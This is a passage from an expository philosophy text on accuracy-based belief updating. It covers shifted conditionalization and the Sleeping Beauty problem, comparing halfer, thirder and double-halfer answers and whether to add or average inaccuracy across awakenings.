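This has the same form as the sum in Greaves and Wallace's theorem, with p⁺ in place of p. The rest of their proof still works if the possible pieces of evidence partition the later states and the agent is certain that what she learns will be true when she learns it. Under those conditions, the best response to E is p⁺(· | E).

It remains to express this in terms of the old credences. Let A⁺ be the proposition that A will be true after the update. Then p⁺(A) is the total credence the agent now gives to states whose successors make A true, which is simply p(A⁺). So the rule that maximizes expected accuracy is

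c_new(A) = c_old(A⁺ | E⁺).

Under shifted conditionalization, the new credence in a proposition is the old credence that it *will be* true after the update, given that the evidence will be true then.

The traveler has only two states to consider:

| State on landing | Credence | Successor | Date she reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, and it is Sunday | 0.9 | On time, and it is Monday | Monday |
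| Late, and it is Monday | 0.1 | Late, and it is Tuesday | Tuesday |

When she reads "Monday", she should adopt her old credences given that tomorrow would be Monday. Only the first row satisfies that condition. Her credences that the ferry was on time and that today is Monday both become 0.9/0.9, or 1.

The rule also works when the evidence is less decisive. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the hotel puts out the previous day's newspaper, whichever day it is. Before the traveler went to bed, her credence that the ferry was on time and she would find a Monday paper was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and her credence that it was late and she would find one was 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If she finds a Monday paper, her new credence that the ferry was on time is 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, as is her credence that today is Monday.

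If A and E are both eternal, A⁺ is A and E⁺ is E, so the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization. It also gives Beauty credence 0.9 when she sees the fairy, because nothing relevant changes its truth value between her waking and seeing the fairy. The rule can also include Schoenfield's correction for evidence that is not a partition, by grouping the later states according to what the agent has learned in them. The traveler's missing overnight step is the move to p⁺, the credences she should have on Monday morning before she looks at the newspaper.

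Schwarz's proof assumes that every state to which the agent gives some credence has exactly one successor, and that no two states share one. If a state had no successor, perhaps because the traveler might die in the night, there would be no later credences to score. If it had several, as can happen to Sleeping Beauty, the formula would not determine which of them to use. If two states shared a successor, the definition of p⁺ could give that successor two different values. For a single agent making a plan, we could avoid this by adding the two credences. But Meacham raises a harder case, in which two people fuse into one. The resulting person has two sets of earlier credences, and a rule for revising "the" old credences does not determine which set to start from.

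Many of the proposed rules agree about agents who stay within these limits. Schwarz, in the blog post *Dynamic rationality*, says he and Meacham arrived at the same rule, and Topey lists several other proposals that give the same results for an agent who always knows who she is and what time it is. Yet Schwarz doubts that he and Meacham have convinced anyone. In his experience, most philosophers reject any rule that directly ties present beliefs to past ones, and think people should form beliefs only on the basis of their present evidence. He replies that if evidence is sensory input, people would then have to give up most of their beliefs about their surroundings whenever they closed their eyes. The traveler example does not decide between these views, because someone who started afresh on Monday morning with the newspaper and a memory of landing the day before would also conclude that the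 ferry was on time.

Another description makes the shift look less like a change of mind. Topey borrows from the philosopher Gareth Evans the idea that someone who thinks "today is fine" and, a day later, "yesterday was fine" has kept a single belief; as Evans puts it, "we must run to keep still". Topey develops this model only for agents who never lose track of time, so as it stands the model does not cover the traveler.

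Schoenfield and Topey both think that there is an accuracy-based case for heeding evidence that one's own reasoning is impaired, but Schoenfield denies that the usual way of evaluating update rules, by the expected accuracy of following them, can supply it. Suppose the pilot's instruments support, to degree 0.99, one answer to whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She correctly works out that she has enough, and then learns that pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only half the time, for lack of oxygen. On Sunday, the supposition that she would be impaired on Monday had no bearing on how much fuel a given set of readings indicated. Under Schoenfield's rule, she should therefore ignore the warning and keep her credence at 0.99. Topey concedes that shifted conditionalization has the same result, but he denies that it is available to a pilot who cannot count on doing the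 calculation correctly. She can instead trust whatever answer she gets, which would give her credence 0.99 in the truth half the time and in a falsehood the other half, for an expected Brier inaccuracy of 0.49. A credence of 0.5 has an inaccuracy of 0.25 whatever the truth is, so Topey concludes that, among the rules available to her, heeding the warning has the higher expected accuracy. Schoenfield also uses this comparison to support heeding the warning, but she treats it as a way of evaluating the *making* of a plan, which allows for the chance that the pilot will fail to carry it out. She holds that ignoring the warning still has the higher expected accuracy by the usual standard, which evaluates following a rule.

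## How to apply expected accuracy to Sleeping Beauty

Shifted conditionalization works only if each of an agent's present states has exactly one successor. Sleeping Beauty's state may have two, because she may go through her next update twice. Arnold Zuboff introduced such cases to philosophers in unpublished work. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) started the debate, which continues today.

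### The experiment and two answers

On Sunday, researchers explain the experiment to Beauty and put her to sleep. They wake her on Monday for a short conversation and then put her back to sleep. If a fair coin lands heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday, and she cannot tell this awakening from Monday's. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes, and what should it be a little later on Monday, when the researchers tell her it is Monday?

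Elga argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, nothing would favor Monday over Tuesday, so she should give the two tails awakenings equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and an untossed fair coin is as likely to land heads as tails. So she should also give "heads and Monday" the same credence as "tails and Monday". The three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and the coin lands heads in only one of them.

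David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up at least once, so in his view she learns nothing relevant to the coin when she wakes. When she hears that it is Monday, she can rule out "tails and Tuesday", and her credence in heads rises to 2/3. She should then be fairly confident that a fair coin will land heads, even if it has not been tossed yet.

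Neither argument is about accuracy. To apply expected accuracy, suppose that on Sunday Beauty plans what credences to have when she wakes. We ask which plan she should then expect to be most accurate. Any plan gives her the same credences at every awakening, because she can't tell the awakenings apart. Her Sunday state has one successor if the coin lands heads, on Monday, but two if it lands tails, on Monday and Tuesday, and we have to decide how to count those two.

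### Choosing which awakenings to score

We could score only Monday's awakening, the one that is sure to happen. Write x for Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes. Her expected Brier inaccuracy about the coin is then

½(1 − x)² + ½x²,

which is lowest at x = 1/2. Because we are scoring her only on Monday, she should also plan to be certain that it is Monday. Schwarz calls this position steadfast halfing.

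If the coin lands tails, a steadfast halfer will wake on Tuesday certain that it is Monday. Schwarz considers a simpler case in which Beauty knows all along that the coin has landed tails. If she is certain of Monday at both awakenings, the Brier inaccuracy of her credence in "it is Monday" is 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. If her credence is 1/2 at both, it is 0.25 each time, or 0.5 in total. He concludes that both awakenings should count equally.

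The right plan for Beauty shouldn't depend on how the coin actually lands. If it did, the right plan after heads would be to wake up certain of heads, and Beauty could be that accurate only by luck. This is a problem for a halfer, who could insist that because nobody interferes with Beauty's memory after heads, Tuesday matters only if the coin actually lands tails.

So we need a way to combine the two tails scores. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, compare adding them with averaging them:

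- expected total inaccuracy = ½(1 − x)² + ½ · 2x²
- expected average inaccuracy = ½(1 − x)² + ½x²

The derivative of the total is 3x − 1, so the total is lowest at x = 1/3. A thirder has an expected total inaccuracy of 0.333, compared with 0.375 for a halfer. The average is again lowest at x = 1/2, with an expected value of 0.25 for a halfer and 0.278 for a thirder.

The online post *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* extends these answers from the Brier score to every strictly proper score. Adding the scores gives tails twice the weight of heads, so Beauty ranks credences just as someone with credence 1/3 in heads would. Averaging the scores gives heads and tails equal weight.

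For the coin alone, averaging and scoring only Monday's awakening give the same formula. They differ about what day it is, and so about what Beauty should believe once she knows:

| What Beauty scores | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, after "it is Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's awakening only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Total over awakenings | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
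| Average over awakenings | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

Conditionalization gives the last column, and it is as safe here as in Fairies and Demons. On the average measure, for example, Beauty's credence in heads becomes (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. The three rows represent the steadfast halfer, the thirder and the Lewisian halfer.

Double halfers, such as Meacham, hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 both when she wakes, unsure of the day, and after she learns that it is Monday. Kierland and Monton reach this result by averaging inaccuracy over her awakenings, because they weight the outcomes by the coin's objective chances instead of by Beauty's credences. Once she knows that it is Monday, there is one awakening to score for heads and one for tails, each with a chance of 1/2. Total and average inaccuracy are then the same, and both are lowest at a credence of 1/2. Kierland and Monton find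 Lewis's answer of 2/3 implausible and deny that conditionalization is always appropriate after memory loss.

Schwarz accepts 2/3, and he argues that Beauty would choose it even on Sunday. Suppose she will learn the day as soon as she wakes, and let y be the credence in heads that she plans to have on learning that it is Monday. If the coin lands tails, this credence is only one of the two that he averages, so its expected inaccuracy is

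½(1 − y)² + ¼y²,

which is lowest at y = 2/3. But Beauty will hear "Monday" whichever way the coin lands, so it is hard to see why her response should matter only half as much after tails.

### Arguments for adding and averaging

Kierland and Monton think Beauty may use either measure. If she wants all her opinions to be as accurate as possible overall, she should add their inaccuracies across awakenings. If she cares only about the opinion she has now, she should average them, because she does not know which awakening this is and the average is her best estimate of her present inaccuracy.

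They don't allow the same choice when the second awakening belongs to someone else. In their Duplicating Beauty case, God makes a perfect copy of Beauty if the coin lands tails. Adding the copy's inaccuracy to Beauty's would again give a credence in heads of 1/3, and with 999 copies it would give about 1/1000. They think a person should not make her own beliefs less accurate to reduce someone else's inaccuracy, so here Beauty should average and stay at 1/2.

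In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, Builes uses this difference to argue against adding. According to time-slice rationality, which Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss have defended, what you should believe now does not depend directly on what you believed earlier, and you should treat your beliefs at other times like other people's beliefs. Sleeping Beauty and Duplicating Beauty differ only in whether the two awakenings belong to the same person. If Beauty adds up only her own inaccuracies, her answer depends on whether they do, which is incompatible with time-slice rationality. Averaging gives 1/2 in both cases. Since Builes, like Kierland and Monton, weights the outcomes by their objective chances, he concludes that anyone who accepts time-slice rationality should be a double halfer.

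A thirder who accepts time-slice rationality could treat the two cases alike by counting the copies too. To rule this out, Builes needs his further claim that a time-slicer should care only about her present inaccuracy. Even then, a thirder can ask why heads and tails should still have equal weight once Beauty is awake. To estimate her present inaccuracy, Beauty needs to know how likely it is that she is now in a heads awakening, and Elga puts that probability at 1/3.

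Double halfing also has an awkward consequence, which Michael Titelbaum pointed out and *A double-halfer embarrassment* (Ackermans 2024) discusses. Suppose the researchers toss a second fair coin on Tuesday that has no effect on Beauty. If a double halfer divides her tails credence equally between the two days, her credence on waking that *today's* coin lands heads is 1/2 + ¼ × ½ = 5/8. A thirder's credence is 1/3 + ⅓ × ½ = 1/2. The Lewisian halfer also gets 5/8, because both kinds of halfer have the same credences on waking.

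Schwarz prefers averaging for different reasons. In his example, Fred lives on a planet called Sunday, which has two moons, Monday and Tuesday. Tonight a machine will scan and destroy Fred's body and build a new one on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, the machine will also build one on Tuesday. If Fred minimizes total inaccuracy, he should plan to wake up with credence 2/3 in tails. By the same reasoning, someone who is unsure whether people constantly split into copies, as they do in some interpretations of quantum mechanics, should become more and more confident that they do, without learning anything.

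Fred's plan would also violate the Reflection principle, which requires his present credence in an eternal proposition to equal the credence he expects to have later. His credence in tails is 1/2 now, and he knows it will be 2/3. Elga had noticed this conflict in Beauty's case and concluded that Reflection has exceptions. Schwarz thinks the principle holds for ideally rational agents who know they are ideal, and he supposes that Fred is one.

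Lewisian halfers have some trouble with Reflection too. On Sunday, Beauty knows that she will have credence 2/3 in heads once she hears that it is Monday. Halfers can reply that her expectation must also include Tuesday, when her credence in heads will be 0. If we average her two later credences after tails, 2/3 and 0, we get 1/3, and the expectation is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/2. But this reply assumes that averaging is the right way to count the two credences.

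Schwarz adds that if accuracy scores are positive, total accuracy favors splitting into many people with poor beliefs over remaining one person with excellent beliefs. If they are negative, as with the Brier score, it favors remaining one person with poor beliefs over becoming many people with excellent ones. He finds both conclusions repugnant and thinks it odd that the sign of the score should decide between them. This is a good reason not to use total accuracy to decide how many believers there should be, but Beauty's plan doesn't affect how many times she wakes. Adding a constant to every score would change the expected total by the same amount for every plan, so the best plan would still give 1/3.

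Schwarz defends a credence of 1/2 in heads but grants that Beauty's evidence supports 1/3. Her knowledge of the experiment equally supports the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. Her being awake rules out "heads and Tuesday", which leaves three equally likely possibilities. But Schwarz thinks rational credences also depend on what one believed before. Beauty may lose her memory, so she cannot count on following the ideal update rule, but she can limit the harm of not following it by averaging. He concludes that her credence in heads should be higher than her present evidence supports.

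This concession weakens the argument from Fred. Schwarz notes that if the coin lands heads, nobody like Fred exists on Tuesday, whereas Beauty still exists then but is asleep. Fred's evidence on waking therefore arguably supports 1/2. Someone who thinks that credences should simply match the evidence can agree that Fred should stay at 1/2 and still be a thirder about Beauty.

### Objections to averaging

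Beauty's best credence in heads depends on how she averages accuracy over her awakenings. *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* considers a Beauty who goes through the experiment repeatedly, with a new coin each week and no memory of earlier awakenings. If she averages accuracy within each week and then adds the weekly averages, her best credence in heads for the current week is 1/2, however many weeks there are. If she averages over all her awakenings, her best credence is 5/12 for two weeks and approaches 1/3 as the number of weeks grows, because in a long series about a third of the awakenings follow heads.

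Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, finds the same kind of dependence in a single run of the experiment. In Schwarz's version, the researchers erase Beauty's memory of Monday only if the coin lands tails. In Lewis's, they erase it however the coin lands. In Elga's, they erase her memory after every awakening, including Tuesday's.

Suppose the coin lands heads in Lewis's version. Beauty sleeps through Tuesday and wakes on Wednesday with no memory of Monday, so on Wednesday she again updates from her Sunday credences. Her Sunday state therefore has two successors after heads, and each gets half the weight:

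| Awakening | Schwarz's version | Lewis's version | Elga's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Heads, Wednesday | not a successor | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Tails, Wednesday | not a successor | not a successor | 1/6 |
| Best credence in heads on Monday or Tuesday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/7 |

Beauty knows when it is Wednesday, so she can plan her Wednesday credences separately. Her credences on Monday and Tuesday should depend only on the weights for heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday. In Lewis's version, these three weights are equal, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. In Elga's version, they are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 2, so her credence in heads should be 3/7.

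Beauty's credence in heads on Monday should not depend on what she will remember on Wednesday. Ackermans illustrates the problem with a case in which she wakes on a million successive days if the coin lands tails and loses her memory after each one. On every day except Monday and Tuesday, she learns the date at once. Under averaging, the single heads awakening has a weight of 1/2 and each tails awakening has a weight of one two-millionth, so on Monday she should have a credence of about 0.999998 in heads, because she would know on so many other days that the coin had landed tails.

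A defender of averaging could deny that Wednesday's awakening is a successor of Beauty's Sunday state. Ackermans replies that it is then unclear where her Wednesday credences come from, if not from her Sunday ones.

As a better repair, he suggests averaging only over awakenings that Beauty cannot tell apart and then adding up the results for the different groups. In Lewis's version, "heads and Monday" gets its full weight of 1/2 back, because Beauty can distinguish it from Wednesday. The two tails awakenings still share a weight of 1/2. Her credence in heads is then 1/2 when she wakes and 2/3 when she hears that it is Monday, as Lewis said. The repaired rule gives the same answers in the other two versions and in the case with a million awakenings.

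Ackermans considers this the best defense of Lewisian halfing but thinks it fails. The calculation scores only the credences Beauty has immediately after waking. She knows on Sunday that she will soon learn that it is Monday and conditionalize, so her plan for waking up also determines her credences after that. If she cares only about accuracy, she should count those later credences too.

Counting the accuracy of Beauty's credences after she hears "Monday" creates a conflict. From Sunday's point of view, her best credence in heads at that stage is 1/2, because she will hear "Monday" whichever way the coin lands. But if she wakes up with the Lewisian halfer's credences, conditionalization raises her credence in heads to 2/3. Ackermans gives the two stages equal weight, measures accuracy at both with the Brier score, and finds that the best compromise is to wake up with a credence in heads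 of about 0.42, which rises to about 0.56 when she hears that it is Monday.

The exact figure depends on the score and on the weight given to the later stage. With the Brier score, any positive weight puts Beauty's waking credence below 1/2, and the credence approaches 3/8 as the weight grows. Including her later credences on Tuesday would not help the halfer, because by then Beauty would have worked out from the researchers' silence that it was Tuesday, and her credences would be perfectly accurate whatever they had been when she woke.

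Total inaccuracy causes no such conflict. It is lowest if Beauty wakes up with credence 1/3 in heads. Conditionalizing on "it is Monday" then raises her credence to 1/2, which is also the best credence for the later stage. Ackermans doubts that there was a good reason to discount the tails awakenings, because on Sunday Beauty thinks she is as likely to go through both of them as the single heads awakening.

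Schwarz applies his averaging rule only to the credences that directly result from an update. He is inclined to judge a plan by all the agent's future beliefs, but he sees trouble with both averaging and adding up their accuracy. Suppose that if a coin lands heads tonight you will die soon after waking up, and if it lands tails you will live a long life. If you average accuracy over all your future beliefs, your credence on waking will matter much more after heads, so you should wake up confident of heads. If you add up accuracy instead, and will never find out how the coin landed, you should wake up confident of tails, because you would hold that belief for so long. Neither result is plausible. So it is not obvious how far ahead Beauty should look, though looking ahead by a few minutes seems harmless.

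### What if Beauty dreams?

Ackermans also has an argument for 1/3 that does not use accuracy scores. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream, one in which she knows she is dreaming, on both Monday and Tuesday morning, however the coin lands. The dream is no evidence about the coin, so while dreaming she should still have credence 1/2 in heads. She does not know what day it is, so she should give some credence to "heads and Tuesday". When the researchers wake her, she can rule that possibility out, and her credence in heads drops below 1/2. If, in the dream, she considered all four combinations of coin and day equally likely, it drops to 1/3. Conditionalizing on having learned that she is awake gives the same result.

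The argument requires the researchers to erase Beauty's memory of Monday even if the coin lands heads. Otherwise a dreamer who could not remember Monday would know that it was not "heads and Tuesday". A halfer might object that Beauty does not dream in the original problem. Ackermans replies that if credences should depend only on evidence, a dream that carries no information about the coin should make no difference. A halfer who uses the repaired average can deny that credences should depend only on evidence, since her rule gives 1/3 if Beauty dreams and 1/2 if she does not. She still has to explain why a dreamless Beauty, who can work out what she would have believed after a dream, should not believe the same thing.
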